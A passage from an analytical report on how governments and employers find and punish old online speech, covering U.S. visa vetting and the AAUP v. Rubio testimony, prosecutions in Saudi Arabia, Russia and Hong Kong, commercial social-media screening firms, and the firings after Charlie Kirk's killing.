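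In June 2025 the State Department made these checks routine for students. *U.S. Department of State Issues Expansion of Online Presence Review Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Foster Global, reports that consular officers must look for the "hostile attitudes" named in Trump's order and review an applicant's entire online presence, which would include old posts. Applicants must set their profiles to public. Since 2019 the standard visa form has asked for the account names they used in the previous five years, so officers usually don't have to work out who owns an account.

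The department then extended the checks to other groups. The dates for students and skilled workers come from a summary by another law firm, Clark Hill's *United States Department of State Announces Expansion of Online Presence Review* (2026). The later dates come from the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) and its September update.

| Since | Visa applicants added |
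|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Students and exchange visitors |
| December 2025 | Skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families |
| 30 March 2026 | Fiancés of U.S. citizens, religious workers, trainees, domestic staff of diplomats, victims of trafficking and other crimes, and some others |
| 1 October 2026 | Foreign journalists, and Canadian and Mexican professionals with their families |

The last extension first became known in August 2026, when the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported on a leaked internal memorandum, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to IANS's *US defends wider social media visa checks* (2026). The department published the requirement on its website six weeks later. Reporters who apply for a visa now have to open every profile to officials of a government they may have criticised.

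A different agency, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, decides on green cards (permanent residence), work permits and citizenship. In April 2025 it began treating antisemitic activity on social media as a reason to refuse applications, and in August it added "anti-Americanism". In its announcement, quoted in United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit by three labour unions, the agency said that benefits should not go to "those who despise the country". Two officials can easily disagree about who meets that criterion, as with the "anti-American" rule in section 5's example.

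Visitors from 42 countries need no visa for a short trip to the United States, only an online permit called an ESTA. In December 2025 the border agency, Customs and Border Protection, proposed requiring applicants to list the social media they had used in the past five years. A year later the question is still optional. Van der Velde (2026), in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, searched the official records on 3 December 2026 and found that the agency had not published the second notice that the procedure normally requires. The agency had tried a similar change in 2021 and 2022 but dropped it after a 15-month review by the White House budget office. In May 2026 an agency official described a narrower plan, in which how much visitors had to disclose would depend on their other answers.

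The same notice also proposed collecting data that may be more useful for finding old speech. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP requests comments on revisions of Form I-94 and ESTA application* lists phone numbers from the past five years and email addresses from the past ten. An applicant can leave a pseudonymous account off a form, but the platform usually has an email address or phone number on file for it. A government that can order the platform to search for either one doesn't need to identify the account's owner from their writing.

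### How officials chose the students

In March 2025, U.S. federal agents began arresting foreign students and scholars who had taken part in campus protests over the war in Gaza. The American Association of University Professors and another academic association sued. Judge William Young heard the case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, over nine days in July, and much of what is known about how the government selected these people comes from its own witnesses.

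Peter Hatch runs the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. His thousand or so analysts usually research criminal networks. In early March his superiors told him to produce reports on protesters, and someone in the leadership, he could not remember who, told him to look at everyone named on the Canary Mission website.

Canary Mission, a private, anonymous pro-Israel group, publishes profiles of more than 5,000 people who, it says, promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Some were listed for signing letters or writing opinion pieces. The group is a list-maker in the sense of section 1, much like the compilers of *Red Channels* in 1950. Hatch had not heard of the site before and testified that he knew none of the people behind it. According to the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs' Proposed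 Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), which cites his testimony, at least 75 percent of his team's leads came from Canary Mission. Others came from Betar, another pro-Israel group, and from Hatch's superiors, who sometimes passed names on by word of mouth.

The government therefore did not have to search any archive to find most of its targets, because Canary Mission had already picked out the remarks and tied them to names, the first two of the four steps in section 1.

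Even so, 5,000 names were too many for Hatch's normal staff. He testified that a few analysts would have needed six months to get through them, and that his agency would not have accepted such a delay. He formed a "Tiger Team" from units that worked on counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cybercrime. It had about ten analysts, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*. At section 4's rate of 2.4 cents per person, a small language model could score 2,000 posts by each of 5,000 people for about 120 dollars. Hatch's analysts also searched government records and news reports, so the jobs aren't identical, but reading time clearly held them up.

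To save time, the team wrote no reports on U.S. citizens, people who were neither students nor academics, people it could not identify with confidence, or people who had not attended a protest. It produced between 100 and 200 reports, which Young estimates covered less than 5 percent of the people it looked at.

Nobody in this process was clearly responsible for judging the speech. If Canary Mission claimed that a student had written an antisemitic article, the analysts checked whether the student had written it, but not whether it was antisemitic. Hatch explained that his office collects facts and does not make assessments. The reports went to Andre Watson, who headed the agency's national security division. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University whose lawyers represented the professors, quotes him admitting that he passed every such report to the State Department.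 There, the senior official John Armstrong relied only on Watson's letters and the attached reports when he recommended that Rubio order the deportation of three permanent residents. Armstrong had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism and believed there was a common understanding of it.

In the terms of section 1, once somebody had found a remark and tied it to a name, an official was almost certain to judge it a breach at Watson's stage. Armstrong warned Rubio that courts would look closely at cases based on protected speech, but Rubio went ahead.

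The court released the files on five people. Agents arrested four of them, and the fifth, the Columbia student Yunseo Chung, obtained a court order before they could arrest her. Three of the five, including Mahmoud Khalil, were permanent residents when officials began proceedings against them. Khalil had represented protesters at Columbia, and his file included an article by Canary Mission.

The speech in these files was fairly recent. The oldest remarks that officials held against Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia student, dated from late 2023, about a year and a half before his arrest in April 2025. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion piece for the student newspaper a year before masked agents seized her on the street. The State Department noted in a memorandum that ICE had given it no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity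 or publicly supported a terrorist organisation, but recommended revoking her visa anyway.

In late March 2025 Rubio told reporters he might have revoked more than 300 visas, and said most were related to the protests. The five cases above do not show how officials handled the rest.

Young found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, never meant to deport every pro-Palestinian foreigner, which might have caused an outcry. They intended "to target a few for speaking out" and so frighten the others into silence. The government's witnesses all denied any policy of deporting people for their opinions, and its lawyers argued that the professors' fear was self-imposed. Young based his finding partly on how officials had publicised the arrests and threatened more, and he judged that the evidence met a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require. The strategy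 he described resembles the one that Hans Josef Horchem recommended in Hamburg in 1971 (section 2). In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional, and the government has appealed. Another federal judge ruled against speech-based deportations in August (Spitalniak 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

### What the United States has automated

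The trial testimony describes people at each step: Canary Mission's compilers, Hatch's analysts, the officials who signed letters, and Rubio. It does not show that a language model found, identified or judged any of the five.

The claim that AI did the work goes back to March 2025, when the news site Axios, citing State Department officials, reported that "Catch and Revoke" would include AI-assisted reviews of the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Young describes the cable of the same name as dealing with alerts from law enforcement systems. The program could include both, but the Axios report alone doesn't prove that officials ever carried out the AI-assisted reviews.

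The labour unions' lawsuit goes further, alleging that the government uses automated tools and AI to watch the online speech of millions of people, mostly visa holders and permanent residents, for opinions it dislikes. The unions filed the latest version of their complaint in May 2026, and a court would still have to test the allegation.

The State Department has said only that its officers use "a variety of methods" for the visa checks. If 600,000 students and exchange visitors apply in a year and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the checks take 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 55 people. If each applicant has written 2,000 posts and an officer spends five seconds on each post, the checks take almost 1.7 million hours, a year's work for more than 900 people. A government could easily afford the first kind of check without software, but reading everyone's "entire online presence"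 would require hundreds of readers or a machine. The written instructions allow either kind of check.

### The government's reasons

Officials defend the checks mainly as a security measure. Armstrong told the court, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." The State Department spokesperson who commented on the vetting of journalists said it protects national security and public safety and helps prevent fraud.

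The published files support this only weakly. According to the professors' filing, only one of the five reports, the one on Chung, mentions criminal charges connected with a protest, which were for disorderly conduct, trespass and obstructing government administration. The file with the closest link to a terrorist organisation concerned Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at Georgetown University whose father-in-law was a senior Hamas figure. ICE also accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda, but Armstrong told Rubio that his own staff had found no further public information about antisemitic conduct by Khan Suri. Armstrong wrote in his memoranda on Khalil, Chung and Mahdawi that Homeland Security had identified no other ground for deporting them, which makes it less likely that officials were keeping stronger evidence secret.

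The other justification is that a visa is "a privilege, not a right". Rubio often explained it with a test: officials should revoke a visa if they would have refused it had they known beforehand what they now know about the holder. Governments do have wide discretion over whom they admit, and a consulate can reasonably refuse an applicant who announces a plan to occupy a library. But the test treats anything officials discover later as if the applicant had disclosed it when applying, so it has no time limit, and a remark from 2016 counts as much as one from last week. The test also fits permanent residents badly, because they no longer depend on a visa.

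### Saudi Arabia: terrorism law and tiny audiences

Saudi courts have imposed much longer sentences for less visible speech. Police detained Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, in January 2021 while she was on holiday in Saudi Arabia. She had fewer than 3,000 followers on Twitter, where she had posted and shared messages supporting imprisoned activists, including Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive. A terrorism court sentenced her to six years in prison in March 2022. That August, appeal judges raised the sentence to 34 years, followed by a 34-year travel ban, under terrorism and cybercrime laws. Later rulings cut the prison term to 27 years and then to four, and she was free by February 2025.

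A tip may have led to her arrest. The Guardian found an exchange on Twitter in which another user, annoyed by her mild criticism of a public transport contract, told her he had reported her through Kollona Amn, a police app that Saudis can use to report crimes and accidents.

Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, had an even smaller audience. Human Rights Watch reported that he had posted on two anonymous accounts with ten followers between them, and that many of his posts shared those of better-known critics. Police arrested him in June 2022, and in July 2023 the same court sentenced him to death over his activity on Twitter and YouTube. The charges came under the 2017 counterterrorism law, whose offences include portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. An appeal court overturned the death sentence in 2024, and judges then sentenced him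 to 30 years in prison.

Almost nobody was reading al-Ghamdi's posts, so it seems unlikely that a follower came across them and was offended. His brother Saeed, an Islamic scholar and government critic who lives in Britain, believes the authorities prosecuted Mohammed to put pressure on Saeed himself. If so, officials chose Mohammed first and then searched his posts, which would not require mass reading because only one person was under review.

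The clearest example of punishment for old posts is the case of Saad Almadi, a Saudi-American retiree who lived in Florida. Police arrested him at Riyadh airport in November 2021 over 14 tweets he had written in the United States over the previous seven years. Some criticised corruption, and one mentioned the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The tweets had caused him no trouble while he was abroad. A court sentenced him to 16 years in prison, and an appeal court raised this to 19. The authorities released him in March 2023 but did not let him leave Saudi Arabia until late 2025.

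The best-documented Saudi method of unmasking pseudonymous critics was bribery. U.S. prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with secretly working for Saudi Arabia. According to the charges, Ali Alzabarah looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 and then fled to Saudi Arabia. In 2022, a San Francisco jury convicted the other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, who had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000.

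The family of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent worker, believes this leak exposed him. Police arrested him in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for satirical tweets from an anonymous account. If the family is right, Saudi agents had identified the account years before he was punished.

In the tests described in section 4, each attempt by an AI agent to identify an account's owner cost one to four dollars. That is far cheaper than bribing an employee, and it leaves no employee for prosecutors to catch. But Alzabarah could see the email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts, which are much stronger evidence than a model's guess based on someone's hobbies and writing style. A government willing to punish the wrong person could still act on the guess. There is no public evidence that Saudi authorities used a language model in any of these cases.

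### Russia: posts older than the ban

Russian courts have punished people for posts that were legal when published. In November 2023 the Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" an extremist organisation, although no such organisation exists, and described the rainbow flag as its symbol. Early in 2024 a court in Saratov fined the photographer Inna Mosina 1,500 roubles, less than 20 dollars, for rainbow flags on her Instagram page. She objected that she had posted them before the ruling. Her lawyer added that the police had written their report before the ruling took effect.

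The court convicted her anyway. Russian courts generally treat a post as a continuing offence for as long as it remains online, so they do not regard such a conviction as retroactive. The effect on the person is much the same as if it were, because they would have to remember every picture they had ever posted and check it against each new ban.

A fine for a forgotten photograph can expose someone to later criminal charges, because a second display of extremist symbols within a year is a crime punishable by up to four years in prison.

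Parliament has also passed a law that explicitly applies to past conduct. In June 2021, days before a Moscow court banned the organisations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny as extremist, President Vladimir Putin signed an act that barred their leaders and supporters from running in elections. It covered what ordinary supporters had done in the year before the ban and what leaders had done in the previous three years. Support could be a donation or a statement on the internet. Election officials used the act that summer against Lev Shlosberg, a liberal politician from Pskov who wanted to run for parliament. Because the act covered past conduct directly, officials did not have to treat an old post as a continuing offence, and deleting the post would not have helped.

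Artists can be prosecuted for older works even if the state has approved of them. The director Yevgenia Berkovich and the playwright Svetlana Petriychuk staged a play about Russian women who marry Islamist fighters they met online. It won two prizes at the Golden Mask, Russia's main theatre awards, in 2022. Police arrested both women in May 2023, more than two years after the first performances, and in July 2024 a military court sentenced each of them to six years for justifying terrorism. An appeal court shortened the sentences by a few months. The prosecution relied on an expert report that found extremist ideology in the play, while the women and their supporters said that it warned against recruitment. The annotators in section 5 also disagree about what a text means.

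The Russian authorities find posts in several ways. Police officers search VK, the country's largest social network, which passes user data to the authorities. Citizens also denounce each other. In 2022, The New York Times studied nearly 160,000 leaked files from one regional office of Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator. The files showed that staff monitored local media and social networks and compiled information on critics of the government.

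In February 2023 Roskomnadzor's technical centre said that it had launched Oculus, a system that searches images and videos for banned content, and that it could analyse more than 200,000 images a day. Such software can detect a rainbow flag more easily than an ironic remark, because the flag looks much the same in every picture. Oculus's role in any particular prosecution is not public. In Mosina's case, an officer could have found the flags within minutes by scrolling through her Instagram page.

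### Hong Kong: an old law comes back into use

The national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020 applies only to acts committed after it took effect, but prosecutors have been able to charge people for earlier speech under an older law. British colonial governments had made it a crime to publish words with "seditious intention". Nobody had been prosecuted for this since Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, until the police revived the offence in September 2020.

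Hong Kong police arrested Yuen Ching-ting, a student at a university in Japan, when she came home in early 2023 to renew her identity card. The case against her covered 13 posts on Facebook and Instagram, some of which called for Hong Kong's independence. The earliest dated from September 2018, and she had written most of them in Japan. She pleaded guilty to sedition, and in November 2023 a magistrate sentenced her to two months in prison. The sedition law was already on the books in 2018, but it had been dormant for decades.

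Two months was a mild sentence compared with those in the other cases. The legislature has since passed a law, in effect since March 2024, that raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with a foreign force.

Prosecutors have also used old articles on a larger scale. The sedition charge against Jimmy Lai, the founder of the newspaper Apple Daily, covered 161 articles published from April 2019 onwards, starting more than a year before the national security law existed. The judges also treated Lai's statements from before the law as evidence of his later intent. They convicted him in December 2025 of sedition and of conspiring with foreign forces, and sentenced him in February 2026 to 20 years in prison. The articles were easy to find because the newspaper had printed them, and the police had twice raided its offices.

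For less prominent people, the authorities rely heavily on informers. The police opened a national security hotline in November 2020 and have received several hundred thousand tips. How they learned of Yuen's posts is not public, and they have not said that software found them.

In the rest of China, the state has watched online speech for much longer, and some officials are evidently interested in language models. OpenAI has banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users asked ChatGPT to help design systems to monitor social media.

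## How do employers use old posts?

A hospital can pay a screening firm about 30 dollars for a report on what an applicant has posted over the years. The firm looks for the applicant's accounts, runs software over the public posts and lists those that fit its risk categories. Employers order these reports alongside checks of criminal records and past jobs. The reports are the closest thing employers can buy today to the review in section 4.

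### What the screening firms sell

A customer orders a check from the American firm Ferretly by entering the applicant's name and email address, according to Ferretly's *FCRA-Compliant Social Media Screening*. (The FCRA is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the U.S. law on reports about consumers.) The software compares details such as name, photo, username and location with an index of a billion profiles, keeps the strong matches and asks the customer to confirm the others. Ferretly's competitor Fama looks for at least three matching details, such as name, location and email address, before it attributes an account to an applicant, according to Fama's *How Does a Social Media Background Check Work?*

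Both firms also use AI for the first review, sorting text, images and video into categories such as threats and drug use. Ferretly flags a post when the model's confidence passes a threshold. It analyses likes and reposts as well as people's own posts, so a joke that someone once liked can end up in a report. A third firm, First Advantage, offers a similar service called *Social Media Screening*. The table gives the firms' own descriptions.

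| | Ferretly | Fama | First Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far back | up to 10 years | 7 years | up to 7 years |
| Categories | 14, including politics | 8 kinds of misconduct | a fixed set |
| Human check of flags | optional | every flag | combined with automation |
| Report ready in | 5 minutes, or about a day with analysts | up to 3 days | 1 to 2 days |

Fama attributes its seven-year limit to U.S. rules on background checks (section 9) and adds that older posts often have little bearing on how someone works today. The limit would protect the nurse in section 1, whose comments were ten years old when she applied. Ferretly's longer search might barely reach them, and a manager who searches her name online has no time limit.

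Two pages of Ferretly's website appear to conflict on whether its reports cover political opinion. According to the compliance page, the AI automatically leaves out political affiliation, along with race, religion and other protected characteristics. But *Behavioral Attributes*, a help page for customers, lists "Politics/Government" among the things the software flags, and gives posts about abortion, the environment and immigration as examples. Both statements can be true if the software hides which party someone belongs to but flags what they wrote about immigration. That would not help the nurse, because her comments were about policy. Customers can also add up to 500 keywords of their own, so a hospital could enter the ally's name.

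Fama says that its customers see only what matters for the job, not every personal opinion. But customers can upload their code of conduct, and the software builds its search criteria from it, according to Fama's *Our Product*. If a code forbade staff to "undermine the alliance", the software might report their political opinions as relevant to the job.

The firms' performance figures are marketing claims. Fama advertises accuracy above 99 percent, which could mean very little. If 1 percent of applicants meet the criterion, a program that never flags anyone is 99 percent accurate. Ferretly advertises a "92%" reduction in risk, but measuring that would require knowing how the rejected applicants would have behaved if hired.

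The price of screening is also far above the cost of having a model read the posts. At Ferretly's starting price of 29 dollars per person, screening the 1.5 million people in section 4's example would cost 43.5 million dollars before any volume discount, while a small language model could score their posts for 36,000 dollars. Customers are presumably paying for account matching, legal paperwork and the firm's profit. A very large employer that built its own system could therefore pay much less than the market price.

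Nobody seems to know how many employers buy these reports. The usual claim is that 70 percent of employers look at applicants' social media, but Ferretly's *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* traces it to a survey of early 2017 and finds no major employer study on such checks since 2020. Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates' Social Media Profiles* (2018) credits the figure to the job site CareerBuilder. That survey presumably counts a manager who glances at a profile the same as one who orders a seven-year report. In an earlier survey, only 5 percent of organisations said they used such information to make hiring decisions, according to *Despite Legal Risks, Companies Still Use Social Media to Screen Employees* (Wright, 2015). Much of the checking is probably done without a screening firm. In Bchex's *Social Media Candidate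 Screening Survey Report*, another vendor's survey, 70 percent reported informal reviews outside any company process.

### Reasons for looking, and mistakes

Employers check old posts mainly because they worry about safety, public trust and people in their care. Ferretly's *2025 Government Agencies* warns public bodies that one employee's actions can draw headlines and damage confidence, and Ferretly's *Government and Education* makes a similar case to police forces, schools and universities. The British youth advocacy charity NYAS asks job candidates to consent to a check in which software produces a risk assessment. Its *Social Media Check Summary* tells them that the report can reveal personality traits, much as the Myers-Briggs questionnaire does, but should be only one part of a wider check.

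These reasons justify some searches much better than others. A school has good grounds to check whether a future caretaker has threatened children, but it learns little about the children's safety from the caretaker's views on immigration.

The firms can reasonably tell critics who would prefer no search at all that managers look anyway and see more than they should. *Addressing Hiring Biases with Social Media Screening* cites a study of 266 American job seekers' Facebook pages, which revealed the religion of 41 percent, the political views of 21 percent and the pregnancy status of 3 percent. An outside firm can remove such details before the manager sees anything. An employer can also do this itself. MTAS's *Social Media and ADA / GINA*, guidance for cities in Tennessee, recommends passing on only verified, job-related findings and recording the search terms. That record would at least give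 a rejected applicant something to challenge.

Public evidence of mistakes by screening software is mostly anecdotal. BetaNews' *The surprising state of social media background checks in 2020* describes a Twitter user who applied to a religious organisation and then published the errors in a Fama report. Seitz's *'They're spending a lot of money on this software'* describes a TikTok user showing pages of what is allegedly another Fama report, with ratings of good or bad for tweets the account holder had liked. Neither case shows how often the software errs, since people with an accurate report have little reason to post it.

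The clearest example of a wrong match comes from a criminal record check. In 2025, a job seeker sued a screening company, alleging that it had reported his twin brother's charges as his and that he lost a job offer as a result. JDP (2025), itself a screening firm, explains that the brothers had similar names and the same date of birth. Firms that match social media accounts also start from names and personal details, so someone could lose a job over a stranger's posts.

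Applicants can ask the firms for their own reports, but they have to know which ones to ask. The company Ferretly has a file on someone only if a customer has ordered one, according to CFPB's *Ferretly*, a page by the U.S. consumer finance regulator. In another lawsuit, applicants accuse the AI hiring company Eightfold of compiling reports on them that they could neither see nor correct. Eightfold replied that it does not "scrape social media", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

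### Federal employees in the United States

The U.S. government already checks many of its employees throughout their careers. Investigators used to repeat a full background check every five or ten years. Now, under a system called continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records. Since 2016, security clearance investigators have also been allowed to read public social media posts, though not to ask for passwords.

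In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, finalised a rule that lets it have employees removed for things they did after joining. President Trump had asked for the rule in a 2025 memorandum, and his examples included late tax returns and misuse of government property, but not speech. Pedersen (2026), in *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct*, points out that the rule could give agencies another way to act on misconduct that continuous vetting uncovers. Federal unions sued over the rule in August. If it survives, whether agencies may treat an old post as misconduct will depend on how officials apply it.

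The agency also asked applicants about their politics directly. From 2025, federal job listings included an essay question on how candidates would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities". *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Judge George O'Toole suspended the question's use on 11 September 2026, finding that the government probably had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs. One federal worker had standing to sue because she had read the question and understood that it asked for her political views. An official could learn the same things by quietly searching her old posts, but she would then have no question to present as evidence in court.

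The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) punished employees for signing a public letter. On 30 June 2025 about 270 current and former employees signed a "Declaration of Dissent", which accused the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters. Three days later the agency put about 140 of them on leave. It eventually fired 20, seven of whom were still on probation, and suspended the rest, according to a letter by 22 senators published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). The agency didn't have to search for the speech or identify the speakers, because they had signed their names.

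Some signers had asked the EPA's ethics officials about the letter beforehand, and the officials saw no problem, according to PEER, a group that represents several of those dismissed. The day before the agency sent the signers home, one of its own lawyers wrote that "the letter is likely protected speech under the First Amendment" and advised against discipline. In August the lawyer warned that courts might find the dismissals to be illegal retaliation. MPR News' *Former Duluth EPA biologists sue Trump administration, alleging they were fired illegally* (2026) quotes these emails from a lawsuit, along with the agency's public position, a "zero-tolerance policy" for staff "unlawfully undermining" the administration's agenda. The emails make the claim that staff acted unlawfully hard to defend, although they don't bind a court.

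The seven employees on probation filed two suits, in Washington and Illinois, on 30 June 2026, exactly a year after the letter. In both, they argue that they signed it in their own time and without agency resources (SEJ, *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*, 2026). In *EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue Over Firing*, Lucas (2026) presents the suits as bureaucrats defying elected leaders and notes that employees on probation could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from federal employees. Six other dismissed employees had taken their cases there in December 2025.

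The seven employees believe the EPA chose them because they had fewer protections, according to Wagner (2026), in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*. That can't fully explain the firings, because 13 of the 20 people fired were not on probation. A separate union lawsuit from September alleges that the agency ended its contract with the union partly to make it easier to discipline signers (Wagner (2026), in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). The agency declined to comment on the seven employees' suits.

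### Loyalty checks return in Germany

Some German states have reintroduced routine loyalty checks, more than thirty years after Bavaria ended the last ones under the Radicals Decree (section 2). *Berufsverbote 2.0*, by Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group that criticised the original checks, describes the situation at the end of 2025. Under a law of April 2024, Brandenburg asks the domestic intelligence service about everyone it plans to appoint as a civil servant. Hamburg's government proposed a similar law in October 2025 that would take effect in 2026 and also cover ordinary public employees. Several other states check future police officers, and some also check judges and prosecutors. In Bavaria, most applicants for other public jobs fill in a questionnaire about more than 200 organisations that the state considers extremist or under extremist influence, and membership of any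 of them leads to an inquiry.

The governments say they want to keep right-wing extremists and Islamists out of public service. One of Humanistische Union's own examples supports their case. A Bavarian police officer who guarded Charlotte Knobloch, a leader of Munich's Jewish community, wrote in chats that she should be gassed. In February 2025 the state's highest administrative court refused to dismiss him and demoted him by one pay grade, partly because he had written only to friends and colleagues. A search of public posts would have missed these messages because they were private.

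The checks also affect the left, and one case was decided on old speech. The Technical University of Munich had told the geographer Benjamin Ruß that he could expect a research post. He declared two left-wing memberships on the questionnaire, and the university refused to hire him after asking the intelligence service about him. A labour court dismissed his claim in August 2024. It held that membership alone would not justify doubts about his loyalty, and relied instead on articles he had written and on statements about, among other things, the protests against the G7 summit in 2015. The judges read these as a call to use unlawful means against the state. Humanistische Union thinks they meant demands such as a broader right to strike. The statements about the summit were nine years old by then, but officials didn't need a language model to find them, because his answers on the questionnaire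 had identified him as someone to ask the intelligence service about.

### Posts about Charlie Kirk

An employer can act on old posts that someone else has found. In July 2018 Disney fired the film director James Gunn after right-wing commentators circulated offensive jokes from his Twitter account. The jokes were 6 to 10 years old (BetaNews, *How Artificial Intelligence unlocks 'extreme' screening tactics*). Disney rehired him the following year.

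The largest recent wave of dismissals over posts followed the killing of Charlie Kirk, founder of the conservative youth movement Turning Point USA, on 10 September 2025. Within two months, employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined more than 600 people for what they said about it, according to *The Charlie Kirk purge*, a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. More than 350 of them worked in education. Reuters considers this an undercount because many employers do not announce dismissals. By comparison, the campaign group Palestine Legal counted more than 160 people fired over pro-Palestinian advocacy in 2024.

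These posts were new, and people mostly found them without automated tools. Chaya Raichik named at least 134 people on her account Libs of TikTok in the first week, and the activist Scott Presler shared posts about 70 people. Followers sent them tips, and Vice President JD Vance urged the public to "call their employer". On 12 September, Presler wrote that he couldn't keep up with the submissions. Peter Hatch's analysts had the same problem with the Canary Mission list (section 6).

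A model that reviewed only public posts would have missed some of the people who were punished. Maria Ruhtenberg, a public defender in Iowa, posted about the shooting of Charlie Kirk where only her Facebook friends could see it, and one of them, whom she barely knew, complained to her office. Her posts included "live by the sword, die by the sword" but also said that whoever shot Kirk should go to prison. Her office received that one complaint and an inquiry from a right-wing news outlet, and fired her less than five days after her first post, according to Michigan Public's *After losing jobs for posting about Charlie Kirk*.

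On 12 September, Clemson University in South Carolina promised to protect free speech after activists attacked Joshua Bregy, a climate scientist, for sharing a post that condemned Kirk's killing but also criticised Kirk. The next day Trump reposted a call to "Defund Clemson". The leaders of the state legislature then demanded action, and the university fired Bregy on 16 September. It later withdrew the dismissal.

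Schools usually cited disruption to learning, and companies cited their values or safety. United Airlines said it had "zero tolerance for politically motivated violence or any attempt to justify it". Some posts fit that description, including one that read "One down, plenty to go". But at least a dozen people were fired or suspended even though they had condemned the shooting, and in at least five cases the campaigners blamed someone for another person's words. Employers flooded with calls had little time to tell these cases apart. A worried employer may also not care whether the accusation is fair, as in the Jean Muir case (section 2).

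Several public employers later paid for acting so quickly.

| Person | Public employer | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Michael, professor | Austin Peay State University, Tennessee | $500,000 and his job back |
| Brittney Brown, biologist | Florida's wildlife agency | $485,000 |
| Suzanne Swierc, health educator | Ball State University, Indiana | $225,000 |
| Melissa Crook, teacher | Creston school district, Iowa | $145,000 |
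| Maria Ruhtenberg, public defender | State of Iowa | $125,000, after she had regained her job on appeal |

These five settlements total $1.48 million. Settlements in all Kirk cases had passed $2 million by late May 2026, according to Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements*, but that includes $835,000 for Larry Bushart, a retired police officer whom a Tennessee county jailed for 37 days over a meme.

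Florida's wildlife agency told the court that it had received "hundreds of citizen contacts" about Brown's post. It could produce only dozens of complaints, and the court imposed sanctions on the agency.

By June 2026, every publicly known resolved case involved a government or public institution, where employees have stronger constitutional protection (section 9). Kimberly Hunt, whom an Arizona construction firm fired over a video, raised more than $88,000 from online donors instead. Most of the people punished seem to have had neither a settlement nor a fundraiser. Reuters had found 19 lawsuits by November 2025, or about one for every 30 people on its list.

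Scores of people who had criticised Kirk deleted their posts or locked their accounts. Brown has begun to speak out online again since her settlement, but Ruhtenberg no longer discusses politics on Facebook.

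## What does cheap rereading change, and what does it leave as it was?

Section 1 multiplies four chances: that somebody finds a remark, ties it to its author and judges it a breach, and that an official acts. Language models can push the first three towards one, but however good they become, the product can't exceed the chance that an official acts.

Suppose 15,000 of the 1.5 million people in section 4's example really have broken the ministry's rule. The ministry can have clerks search for keywords or have a model read everything. The percentages are invented.

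| | Clerks | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the remark | 10% | 95% |
| Ties it to its author | 50% | 80% |
| Judges it a breach | 60% | 90% |
| Cases that reach the ministry | 450 | 10,260 |
| Dismissals if the ministry acts on one case in five | 90 | 2,052 |
| Dismissals if it can hold only 90 hearings | 90 | 90 |

Acting on one case in five is realistic, since Lower Saxony rejected 19 percent of the applicants its intelligence service raised concerns about (section 2). A ministry that kept to that share would dismiss about 23 times as many people with the model as without it. A flawless model would bring dismissals to 3,000, and they could rise further only if the ministry became harsher.

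But the ministry may act on so few cases because it has lawyers for only 90 hearings a year. In that case the model adds no dismissals, and the share of cases the ministry acts on falls from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. The model does change who the 90 are. The clerks' 450 cases were mostly people whose remarks were easy to find, and the ministry had to choose its 90 from among them. With 10,260 cases it can choose union organisers, or people who have annoyed a manager. A quota like the ones Chinese officials had to fill in 1957 works the same way, because the number is set in advance.

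A ministry can use a search of everyone even if the search flags too many people to give each a hearing. If it only wants 90 examples, it can sort the list by score, start at the top and ignore the rest. A ministry that had to give a hearing to everyone flagged in section 5's main example would get stuck, as the denazification tribunals did.

### Screening everyone

Under West Germany's checks, mild critics had little to fear if they were outside the circles that the intelligence service already watched (section 2). They lose that protection when a model reads everybody's posts, so the change is largest for them.

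Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model that makes this precise. Each person chooses how much dissent to express, a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The authority notices it with probability

$$\nu + (1-\nu)\,a$$

where $\nu$ is the level of surveillance, also between 0 and 1. With surveillance at 0.1, the authority notices a loud critic ($a = 0.9$) 91 percent of the time and a quiet one ($a = 0.1$) 19 percent of the time. If surveillance rises to 1, it notices both every time. That adds 9 percentage points for the loud critic and 81 for the quiet one.

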